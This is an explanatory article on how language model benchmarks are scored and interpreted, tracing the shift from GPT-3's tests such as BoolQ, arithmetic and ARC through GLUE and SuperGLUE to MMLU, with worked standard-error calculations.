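# How tests of language models moved from BoolQ and arithmetic to expert-level science

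## What is a language model benchmark, and how should a score be read?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside evaluators use to compare models. Nobody can determine a model's abilities by inspecting its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so people have to give the model a task and see how it does. Two laboratories can compare their results only if they use the same task.

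### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark question might read, "A library has 7 shelves with 12 atlases on each, and lends out 59 atlases. How many are left? (A) 15 (B) 25 (C) 35 (D) 143." A benchmark may contain hundreds or thousands of such questions, along with an answer key that lists the answers counted as correct (here, B). The evaluator puts each question into a prompt, which is all the text the model receives, including any instruction such as "answer with a single letter". A metric then turns the model's answers into a number. The usual metric is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's answer agrees with the key. When the model has to write its own answer, many benchmarks use exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is correct, so answering 24 instead of 25 would earn nothing.

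The grader is often a short program that searches the model's output for a fixed pattern, so a model that works out the right number but words its answer differently gets no credit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, measured three older models at 13% to 15% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option questions in graduate-level science. Those scores were below the 25% expected from blind guessing because the models had failed to put their answers in the required form.

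The chance level is the score that guessing would earn, which is 25% on four-option questions. The meaning of a score depends on this level. A score of 62.5% is halfway from chance to a perfect score on four-option questions, but only a quarter of the way on yes/no questions, where guessing earns 50%. When answers are free-form and graded by exact match, the chance level is close to zero.

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test under stated conditions, and readers need to know both the group and the conditions. The *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, an evaluation company, gives two human scores on the same 198 questions: 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts who could search the web. A model that scores 50% therefore does better than the non-experts but worse than the experts. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports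 on benchmarks for models that handle images as well as text, and found that only 49 gave a human baseline and only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, would require developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the evaluators recruited them and under what conditions they worked.

### One question, several ways of asking it

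The same model can earn very different scores on the same questions, depending on what it is given before it answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, set out most of the vocabulary for describing these differences.

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the task before the test. For the atlas question, developers would train the model on thousands of similar word problems with their answers, which changes its parameters. Zero-shot testing skips this training, and the prompt contains only an instruction and the atlas question. Few-shot testing also leaves the parameters unchanged, but the prompt includes a few solved problems before the atlas question (for example, a bus carries 30 people, 12 get off, and the answer is 18). GPT-3 typically received between 10 and 100 such examples.

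A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Here the model might write, "Seven shelves of twelve make 84 atlases, and 84 minus 59 leaves 25, so the answer is B." Evaluators can prompt for this reasoning in few-shot testing by including it in the examples, or in zero-shot testing by telling the model to think step by step.

The number of examples in the prompt can affect a score more than the choice of model. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, Brown and colleagues measured GPT-3 at 14.4% with no examples, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with 64. Google's T5-11B, a smaller fine-tuned model, had scored 37.4%. GPT-3 was therefore 23 points worse than T5-11B with no examples and about 4 points better with 64.

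Chain-of-thought prompting had an even larger effect. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The model solved 17.9% of them with ordinary few-shot examples, and 56.9% with eight examples that included written reasoning steps. Accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary examples when models printed a row of dots instead of the reasoning, or gave the reasoning after the answer. Not every model benefited, and the accuracy of a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4%.

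PaLM's score rose from 18% to 57% with no change to its parameters, though on a chart of progress the jump would look like a new generation of models. Scores are comparable only when evaluators obtain them in the same way, and evaluators rarely match every detail. Epoch AI looked at four software packages for running GPQA Diamond and found that they differed in prompt wording and default temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. When it tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. That difference was not statistically significant, because the test's 198 questions are too few to measure a score so precisely. Scores also varied with the company hosting an open model, partly because some hosts returned errors or cut answers short.

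### The standard error of a score

A model would score somewhat higher or lower on a benchmark if its questions were replaced with others of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool, to estimate how far the score on the sample is likely to be from the score on the whole pool.

Let p be the model's accuracy on the pool. On any one question the model earns 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its average is p. The variance is the average squared distance from that average, p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Over n independent questions the variances add up to np(1 − p). The score is the total divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance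 between the score and p. Since nobody knows p, evaluators put the observed score s in its place:

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

When n is large, about 95% of the scores from repeated samples would fall within 1.96 standard errors of p, so the usual 95% interval is s ± 1.96 × SE.

Suppose a model scores 95% on 198 questions. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 198) ≈ 0.0155, or about 1.5 points, so the interval is roughly plus or minus 3 points, from 92% to 98%. If a model scores 91% on 3,200 questions, the standard error is √(0.91 × 0.09 / 3,200) ≈ 0.0051, or about 0.5 points, and the interval runs from 90% to 92%.

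Comparing two models is harder than measuring one because both scores carry error. The standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For two models near 95% on 198 questions, this is 2.2 points, so the gap must exceed about 4.3 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. For two models near 91% on 3,200 questions, the threshold is 1.4 points. When evaluators have both models' answers, Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which is more precise because models tend to miss the same questions and the shared difficulty cancels out. If the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.5, the thresholds drop to about 3 points and 1 point. A one-point lead is therefore borderline on the larger test, but on the smaller one it amounts to two questions and gives no basis for ranking the models.

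Leaderboards rank models even when their scores differ by less than two questions. As of 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. The gap between first and third is a question and a half. Artificial Analysis's own list has GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% and 96.1%, under two different settings, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%.

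The formula also shows that the error is largest for scores near 50%. If only their overall scores were known, two models near 60% on 3,200 questions would have to differ by about 2.4 points for the gap to exceed the noise. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise, and evaluators have mostly published scores without error bars.

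Running a test repeatedly averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the luck of which questions were included. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that an evaluator can reliably detect a gap of 13.2 points between two models' scores with one answer per question, and a gap of 7.5 points with ten. The example assumes that a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so it is too pessimistic for models near the top of a test but a fair guide for models in the middle.

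In other ways, the simple formula understates uncertainty. It treats questions as independent, but on reading tests several questions often share one passage. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one such test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the formula also fails on small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the score has no uncertainty. The researchers recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which never has zero width. For a score of 95% on 198 questions, it runs from about 91% to 97%, slightly lower than the simple interval.

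Three more terms describe what can go wrong with a test as models improve. The ceiling is the highest score a model can reach in practice, which is below 100% when some questions or answer keys are faulty. A test is saturated when the best models score near that ceiling and evaluators can no longer use it to tell them apart. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models for this reason. A test on which models match people is not necessarily saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that models can reach the human baseline and still differ measurably from one another. Contamination is the presence of test questions or close variants in a model's training data, which may let the model recall an answer it could not have worked out.

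### How far to trust a developer's own score

Many published scores come from the companies that built the models, which choose the prompt and settings and have an interest in the result. Epoch AI checked such scores on GPQA Diamond by comparing them with its own. For each of eight developers, it used the best model released between 2023 and 2025 that it had tested itself. Mistral had published no score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral endorsed.

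| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
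| Mistral Large 2407 (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The developer's figure is higher in six of the eight pairs, but eight tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. The average excess is about 0.7 points. Epoch AI also found no sign that developers had inflated their scores by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer.

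This is good evidence against large exaggeration but weak evidence against small exaggeration. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a developer could have overstated a score by 4 to 6 points and still passed the check. The check is also more lenient than it had to be, because its standard errors include the chance variation from which questions are in the test. Both sides ran the same 198 questions, so that variation cannot explain a difference between their scores. The comparison also covers only one model per developer on one simple multiple-choice test. Evaluators can affect the score more on tasks that a model completes through many actions with tools. Epoch AI reports that changing the software around GPT-5 made a difference of up to 11% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair.

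Even on GPQA Diamond, two measurements of the same model have differed widely. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% across 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in how it and Anthropic ran the test, but could not determine which ones, because those who run benchmarks often do not publish the prompt and temperature they used.

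## What did BoolQ, arithmetic and the other GPT-3 tests measure?

When OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, researchers usually got good scores on a language test by fine-tuning a model on thousands of examples of that test. Brown and colleagues wanted to show that a large enough model could instead learn a task from an instruction and a few examples in its prompt. Collecting a training set for every new task is expensive, and people rarely need one to learn a task. Brown and colleagues also worried that fine-tuned models learn accidental patterns in a narrow training set, so that their scores exaggerate their ability. Earlier attempts to do without fine-tuning had produced poor results, with GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, correctly answering only 4% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google.

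Brown and colleagues expected larger models to be better at learning a task from examples in the prompt. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same amount of text and tested each with no examples, one example and a few examples. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest model.

This aim shaped the choice of tests. The suite combined more than two dozen existing datasets with several new tasks, which Brown and colleagues wrote so that the test questions were unlikely to be in the training data. The tests were not chosen mainly for being hard for the best systems. Fine-tuned systems had already matched the human score on some of the existing tests, and a pocket calculator could solve all the new arithmetic problems. GPT-3's results varied widely. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4% when given a few examples,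 against a previous best of 68.0%. On the high-school part of RACE, a set of English reading exams, it scored 46.8%, while the best fine-tuned system scored 90.0%.

### BoolQ: yes/no questions from Google users

BoolQ, short for Boolean Questions, contains about 16,000 yes/no questions, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that holds the answer. For earlier reading tests, researchers had paid people to write statements that a passage supported or contradicted, but the writers tended to produce statements that a reader could check by matching words. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) designed BoolQ to fix this weakness by using questions from people who wanted to know the answer.

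To build BoolQ, Clark and colleagues started with anonymised Google queries. They kept those that were long enough, began with one of 13 words, such as "did", "is" or "can", and returned a Wikipedia page among the first five results. Before seeing the page, an annotator judged whether the question was clear and factual. If it was, the annotator searched the article for a passage with enough information to answer it, and marked the answer as yes or no. This produced 13,000 questions, and Clark and colleagues took another 3,000 from Natural Questions. About 9,400 of the total are for training, 3,200 for development (trying out and adjusting a method) and 3,200 for the final test.

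One of the questions is "Is the sea snake the most venomous snake?" According to its passage, the inland taipan has the most toxic venom of any snake, drop for drop. The reader has to work out that the sea snake therefore cannot come first, so the answer is no. Clark and colleagues sorted a sample of questions by the kind of inference they need:

| What the reader has to do | Share (%) | Example |
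|---|---|---|
| Recognise a paraphrase | 38.7 | Is Tim Brown in the Hall of Fame? (The passage mentions his induction.) |
| Use an example or counterexample | 11.8 | Are there any nuclear power plants in Michigan? (Three supply the state with electricity.) |
| Add a fact from general knowledge | 8.5 | Was *Designated Survivor* filmed in the White House? (The crew filmed it in Toronto.) |
| See what the wording takes for granted | 8.5 | Is static pressure the same as atmospheric pressure? (Aircraft designers try to bring the two close together.) |
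| Notice that something is missing | 6.6 | Did Bonnie Blair's daughter make the Olympic team? (The passage mentions only that she competed in the trials.) |
| Make some other inference | 25.9 | Is the sea snake the most venomous snake? |

About 62% of BoolQ's answers are yes, so a program that always answers "yes" scores 62%, which is a better baseline than the 50% expected from a coin toss. To test whether a model could do well without both the question and the passage, Clark and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large, a Google model from 2018, on the questions alone and then on the passages alone. It scored 64.5% and 66.7% on the development questions, only slightly above the baseline. This is good evidence that a model of that period needed both parts, but weaker evidence about later models, which learned far more of Wikipedia's content in training and may be able to answer whether there are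 blue whales in the Atlantic without a passage.

The human accuracy of 90% on BoolQ is based on 110 questions. Three of the researchers who created BoolQ answered these questions, settled their disagreements by discussion, and compared their answers with the annotators'. The two sets of answers matched on 99 questions. Of the other 11, six were debatable, and the annotator had misread the passage on five. The standard error formula gives this score a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 96%.

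To build a larger dataset, Clark and colleagues used only one annotator per question, so the annotators' answers are also BoolQ's answer key. Someone who always gave the answer that the three researchers agreed on would therefore score only about 90%, so the human baseline is also a rough estimate of the highest score to expect from a model.

### GPT-3's score on BoolQ

BoolQ was one of eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests with a public leaderboard. For each BoolQ question, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with 32 solved examples, followed by the passage, the question and the word "answer". They then compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the two possible answers and counted the more probable answer as its choice, so GPT-3 did not have to write anything.

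GPT-3 scored 76.4% on BoolQ, and BERT-Large, fine-tuned on the test's training questions, scored 77.4%. With 3,200 test questions, that one-point gap is within the noise, so GPT-3 had matched the older model with 32 examples instead of thousands, although it had more than 500 times as many parameters. The best fine-tuned system scored 91.0% and had already reached the human score. BoolQ could therefore show how far GPT-3 was behind other systems, but it had almost no room left to measure improvements on the best one.

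Scores on the BoolQ development questions depended heavily on the size of the model and on the prompt. With 32 examples, the three smallest models scored 62% or less, no better than always answering "yes". The model with 13 billion parameters scored 70.2%, and the largest 77.5%. Without any examples, the largest model scored only 60.5%, below that baseline and below the 67.1% of a version with 2.7 billion parameters, also tested without examples. One example raised the largest model's score to 76.7%, and the other 31 added less than a point. Most of the gain from few-shot testing on BoolQ seems to have come from showing the model what sort of answer should follow the passage, since one solved question can do that but cannot teach a model to draw inferences from Wikipedia.

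ALBERT, a much smaller model with 223 million parameters, soon did better than GPT-3 on BoolQ with the same number of labelled examples. In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze (2020) rewrote each question as a sentence with a blank, to be filled with a word such as "yes" or "no", and fine-tuned several copies of ALBERT on 32 examples. They used these copies to label a larger set of questions that came without answers, then trained a final model on the result. It scored 79.1% on the test questions, and a version that repeated the labelling in several rounds scored 81.2%. The comparison is not entirely equal, because GPT-3's parameters did not change and it had no unlabelled questions to learn from. But it shows that a model did not have to be very large to score 76% on BoolQ. GPT-3 was new in that one unchanged model could attempt BoolQ, translation and addition.

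### Ten tests of arithmetic

Brown and colleagues wrote ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each. Eight covered addition and subtraction with numbers of two to five digits, one covered two-digit multiplication, and one covered calculations with three one-digit numbers and a pair of brackets. The problems were in words, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the answer key exactly. The answers in the key were calculated, so none were debatable, as some of BoolQ's were.

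| Task | GPT-3 with a few examples (%) |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9 |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2 |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26 |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2 |
| One-digit calculations with brackets, such as 9 × (7 + 5) | 21.3 |

Smaller models did far worse. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time and scored below 10% on the other arithmetic tests. The largest, 13 times its size, scored 80.2% on three-digit addition. Exact-match scoring may explain part of this jump, because it gives no credit for getting most of the digits right.

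GPT-3 might have been recalling sums from its training text instead of working them out. To test this, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for each of their three-digit problems, written either with a plus or minus sign or in words. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search would have missed a sum in a printed table or in unusual wording, but memory is still an unlikely explanation for the three-digit results. There are a million ways to pair two numbers below 1,000, and GPT-3 solved four in five of a random sample. The perfect score on two-digit addition is much weaker evidence of calculation, because only 10,000 such problems exist and a large part of the web could easily contain most of them.

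GPT-3's mistakes also suggest that it was calculating rather than looking up answers. Brown and colleagues noticed that it often failed to carry a 1. Forgetting the carry from the units column in 556 + 497, for example, gives 1043 instead of 1053. Looking up answers would not explain this kind of mistake. They concluded that GPT-3 was attempting the calculation, although they did not count how many of its errors were of this kind.

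If so, it had not learned a method that worked for numbers of any length. A pupil who can add three-digit numbers in columns can add five-digit numbers by repeating the same step twice more, but GPT-3's accuracy fell from 80% to about 10%. GPT-3 was also 14 points better at three-digit subtraction than at three-digit addition, which is far too large a gap to be noise with 2,000 problems in each test. The school method should be about as reliable for both, because carrying and borrowing are equally common with random digits. One possible reason for the gap is that subtraction has shorter answers, since the sum of two random numbers below 1,000 has four digits about half the time and the difference never does.

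GPT-3's low score on calculations with brackets suggests that it struggled to do several steps without writing them down. 9 × (7 + 5) uses small numbers but takes two steps, and the examples in the prompt went straight from the question to the answer, so GPT-3 had to produce 108 without first writing down 12. The battery therefore measured how much arithmetic a model could do without written working. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets models to write out intermediate steps, came two years later.

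### ARC: science questions for ages 8 to 13

The hardest science test in the GPT-3 suite was the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) gathered 7,787 multiple-choice questions, most with four options, from standardised tests for American pupils in grades 3 to 9, typically aged 8 to 13. Simple programs could answer many of the questions in earlier exam collections, so scores on those collections could rise even if models improved only on the easy questions.

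To prevent this, they ran two simple programs on every question. The first was a search engine. It looked up the question together with each option in a collection of web text of about 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and chose the option that had the best-matching sentence. The second measured how strongly the words in the question and in each option go together. For two words or phrases x and y, it calculated their pointwise mutual information:

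PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur within ten words of each other, and p(x) p(y) is what that probability would be if they were independent. A positive value means x and y occur together more often than they would by chance. The program averaged these values for each option and chose the option with the highest average.

Both programs correctly answered that a barometer measures air pressure. The web has many sentences stating this, and "barometer" often appears near "pressure". Both failed on "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?", where the options were luster, mass, weight and hardness. No sentence in the collection stated that luster, the correct answer, can be determined by looking, and "mineral" often appears near "hardness". The 2,590 questions that both programs failed became the Challenge set,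 and the other 5,197 became the Easy set. This is an early case of adversarial filtering, which keeps only the questions that chosen models answer wrongly.

The filter also picked out questions that were hard for other systems of 2018. Several question-answering systems, including some of the best neural networks for other reading tests, scored between 20% and 27% on the Challenge set, where guessing would score 25%. Most of them scored 50% to 63% on the Easy set. The Challenge questions are not necessarily harder for children, though. The mix of school grades is almost the same in both sets, with eighth-grade questions making up 41% of each.

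It is also hard to say what kind of thinking the Challenge questions require. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues sorted 100 of them by type of knowledge and reasoning, but Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, objected that the types were not clearly defined. Boratko and colleagues wrote new definitions and had ten annotators apply them. They also found that a collection of science sentences released with ARC often contained the text needed to answer a question, but a simple search returned irrelevant sentences, so for many questions the hard part was finding and combining the right facts.

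In 2020 GPT-3 could write passable news articles, but it scored only 51.5% on the Challenge set of school science questions when given a few examples. That was twice the chance level and close to the 55.9% of RoBERTa, a fine-tuned model in the style of BERT, but far below the best fine-tuned system, which scored 78.5%. GPT-3 scored 70.1% on the Easy set, where the best score was 92.0%.

The way Brown and colleagues scored the answers probably made GPT-3 look worse at science than it was. One of the Challenge questions is about George, who wants to warm his hands by rubbing them, and which skin surface will produce the most heat. The options are dry palms, wet palms, and palms covered with oil or with lotion. GPT-3 never saw these options side by side. The evaluators gave it the question and measured how probable it found each option as a continuation. Some phrases are common whatever the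 question, so they corrected for this:

score of an option = P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:")

Each option was scored without showing GPT-3 the others, and the one with the highest score counted as its choice. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, argues that this method is the main reason ARC-Challenge has looked harder than ARC-Easy for modern models, and found that showing all the options together can raise accuracy by as much as 35%. Those experiments used later models, so they do not show what GPT-3 would have scored. Still, any chart that compares its 51.5% with a recent score should include a note about the method.

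Researchers still use ARC-Challenge with small models. For example, *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) reports an experiment on 256 ARC-Challenge questions with a Qwen3 model of 1.7 billion parameters, about a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

### Comparing two sentences

GPT-3 was weakest on tasks that involved comparing two pieces of text. In WiC, short for Words in Context, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In one pair, an outfitter provides everything for a safari in one sentence and a man buys boots from an outfitter in the other, and the listed answer is no. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, where guessing earns 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several wordings of the task, but none helped. A fine-tuned BERT-Large scored 69.6%.

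GPT-3 scored 0.0% on WiC with no examples in the prompt, which Schick and Schütze pointed out but could not explain. A model that knew nothing about word meanings would get about half the questions right by always giving the same answer. The score of zero must therefore come from the prompt or the scoring, and does not measure what the model knew.

The other weak spot was Adversarial Natural Language Inference (ANLI), in which the model reads a short passage and decides whether a statement about it is true, false or neither. In one item, a politician complains that opponents have just expanded a tax loophole, and the statement is that the loophole is now gone (false). ANLI has three rounds of items, chosen because they were difficult for the models of the time. GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds, where guessing earns about 33%. Only the third result, for which Brown and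 colleagues give a standard error of 1.2 points, is clearly better than guessing. It is almost halfway between chance and the best fine-tuned system's 48.3%. All the smaller models scored at chance.

Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was partly to blame. It processes text from left to right, while models such as BERT use the words on both sides of each position, which should help on tasks that involve looking back and comparing. Schick and Schütze's results suggest that this is not the full explanation. ALBERT also uses both sides, and with 32 labelled examples it scored 50.7% and 49.3% on WiC in its two versions, no better than GPT-3. It seems more likely that 32 examples were too few for any model of that period to learn this task.

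### Learning a task or recognising it

The word puzzles came closest to testing the paper's main claim. In one of them, Brown and colleagues put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of common English words, so that "succession" became "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and GPT-3 had to recover the original. People rarely write words this way, so GPT-3 was unlikely to have been trained on the task. The puzzle is also harder for GPT-3 than it looks, because the model receives text in chunks that average about 0.7 of a word, not letter by letter. It still recovered about 67% of the words after 100 examples. On another puzzle, which reversed the letters, it got less than 1% right.

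The effect of adding examples differed greatly between tests:

| Test | No examples (%) | One example (%) | A few examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (development questions) | 60.5 | 76.7 | 77.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Removing symbols from words | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |

On ARC, examples in the prompt made no measurable difference. Questions about other topics could not supply science that GPT-3 had not picked up in training. On BoolQ, the first example produced nearly all of the improvement. GPT-3 kept improving substantially after the first example only on the symbol puzzle, as one would expect if it was learning something new from its prompt.

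Brown and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell how often GPT-3 learned a task from its prompt and how often it recognised one it had met in training. They thought it most plausibly learned the word puzzles from the prompt, but must have learned translation in training. On most of these tests, the few-shot score depended mainly on what the model already knew and whether the prompt brought it out, rather than on how quickly the model learned. Schick and Schütze found the same pattern across SuperGLUE, where 32 examples usually gave GPT-3 only slightly better results than one.

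The suite was useful for comparing models of different sizes, since all eight took the same tests in the same way. It was a less reliable guide to what GPT-3 could do outside the tests. GPT-3 scored 82.8% on PIQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday physics, beating the best fine-tuned system's 79.4%, although some of the test's source material may have been in GPT-3's training data. Yet Brown and colleagues noticed that the model had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

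The suite also contained little that an educated adult would find difficult. None of its tests required university-level science or a long piece of work. In the longest writing task, GPT-3 produced news articles of about 500 words. Brown and colleagues showed people a mixture of real articles and ones by GPT-3. The readers told them apart 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 88% for articles from a deliberately bad model.

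One test allowed a comparison between GPT-3 and college applicants. It had 374 five-option analogy questions of the kind that appeared until 2005 in the SAT, the American college entrance test. GPT-3 scored 65.2% when given a few examples, while the average applicant had scored 57%.

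## How did testing move from language tasks to school and professional exams?

SuperGLUE, the set of language tasks that includes BoolQ and WiC, had replaced an earlier set, GLUE, on which systems outscored people within about a year. From 2020, researchers turned from reading tasks to questions that people study for, such as those from school mathematics, medical licensing exams and the bar exam.

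### GLUE and SuperGLUE

In 2018 most language systems did only one job. A program that sorted film reviews, for example, could not compare two questions. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built *GLUE* to reward systems that applied what they learned on one task to another. It combines nine English tasks from existing datasets and averages the nine scores into one. In one task the system judges whether a sentence is grammatical, in another whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and in several others whether one sentence follows from another. Each task has between 634 and 393,000 training examples, which developers could use for fine-tuning.

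The best average score on GLUE rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019. To measure how well people did, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then had five workers label each of up to 500 test items. The majority answers averaged 87.1. Microsoft passed that human average with 87.6 on 6 June 2019, less than two weeks after Nangia and Bowman had noted the record of 83.9.

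Most of Microsoft's final gain came from one task, working out what a pronoun refers to. For example, a system reads that councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and has to decide who "they" are. Earlier systems scored 65.1, the same as a program that always gives the most common answer. Microsoft's method scored 89.0. Each task counts for a ninth of the average, so this added about 2.7 points, and without it the system would have stayed near 85. It still scored below people on pronouns (95.9) but made up the difference on other tasks.

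On GLUE's Quora questions, BERT scored 89.3% and the crowdworkers 80.4%. Nangia and Bowman thought the workers had trouble guessing which questions Quora's labellers counted as "the same", since the workers had seen 20 examples and BERT had seen 364,000. Across the nine tasks, people led BERT by 6.6 points overall and by 10.2 points on items where all five workers agreed. A system that passed the GLUE human baseline was therefore better than briefly trained crowdworkers at reproducing a dataset's labels, which is a much smaller achievement than understanding English as well as people do.

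For *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and asked other researchers to propose new ones. Of the roughly 30 proposals, they dropped those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training. One of the new tasks gives the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. The tasks had to be ones that most college-educated English speakers could do, so they excluded anything that needed specialist knowledge, such as medical notes or scientific papers. BERT averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning, and people averaged 89.8.

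This gap lasted about a year and a half. According to *DeBERTa* (2020), a Microsoft model of that name first passed the human baseline in December 2020, with a score of 89.9. Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, reports that a Google system reached 90.2 on 5 January 2021 and that a combination of DeBERTa models reached 90.3 the next day. Leads of a few tenths of a point mean little, because the baseline is much less exact than that. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) notes that the baseline mixes figures from several papers, and that the human score on one task comes from only 100 test items.

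Microsoft wrote that DeBERTa was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* reports that Samuel Bowman, who helped create GLUE and SuperGLUE, thought SuperGLUE could probably detect little further progress and knew of no successor on the way. In 2026, both are of only historical interest to anyone comparing frontier models.

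### MMLU: 57 subjects and no passage

In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (September 2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues argued that GLUE and SuperGLUE had to be missing something, because models with near-human scores on them were still well below people at understanding language. Models had trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, but hardly any test covered the specialised subjects in them.

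The test by Hendrycks and colleagues, usually called MMLU, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Unlike BoolQ, MMLU supplies no passage, so a model has to rely on knowledge from pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text. MMLU also has no large training set, since Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned that people learn law mainly from books and lectures, and that nobody could learn all of it from the fewer than 5,000 bar exam questions available.

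"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" tested GPT-3 with a prompt that named the subject, gave five solved questions, and then presented a new question with four options. The model's answer was whichever of the letters A to D it gave the highest probability. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, or 37.7% without the solved questions, while three smaller versions stayed near the chance level of 25%. Its best subject was US foreign policy, at 69%, and its worst was college chemistry, at 26%.

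Unlike a typical student, GPT-3 did better on college medicine (47.4%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%). It could state the order of operations, with brackets first, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. When asked how many chromosomes a human body cell contains, it assigned 97.5% confidence to 23, which is the number of pairs.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5% on the test. They estimated that experts would score 89.8%. For exams with published results, they used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which is about 87% for the medical licensing exam. For the rest, they made an educated guess. The expert estimate describes a hypothetical panel with a strong candidate for every subject, and no actual person or group achieved it.

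Scores then rose quickly. Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on MMLU, listed the early records in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. The last two rows below extend his list to GPT-4.

| Model | Date | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 60.0 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 67.5 |
| Flan-PaLM (Google) | October 2022 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 86.4 |

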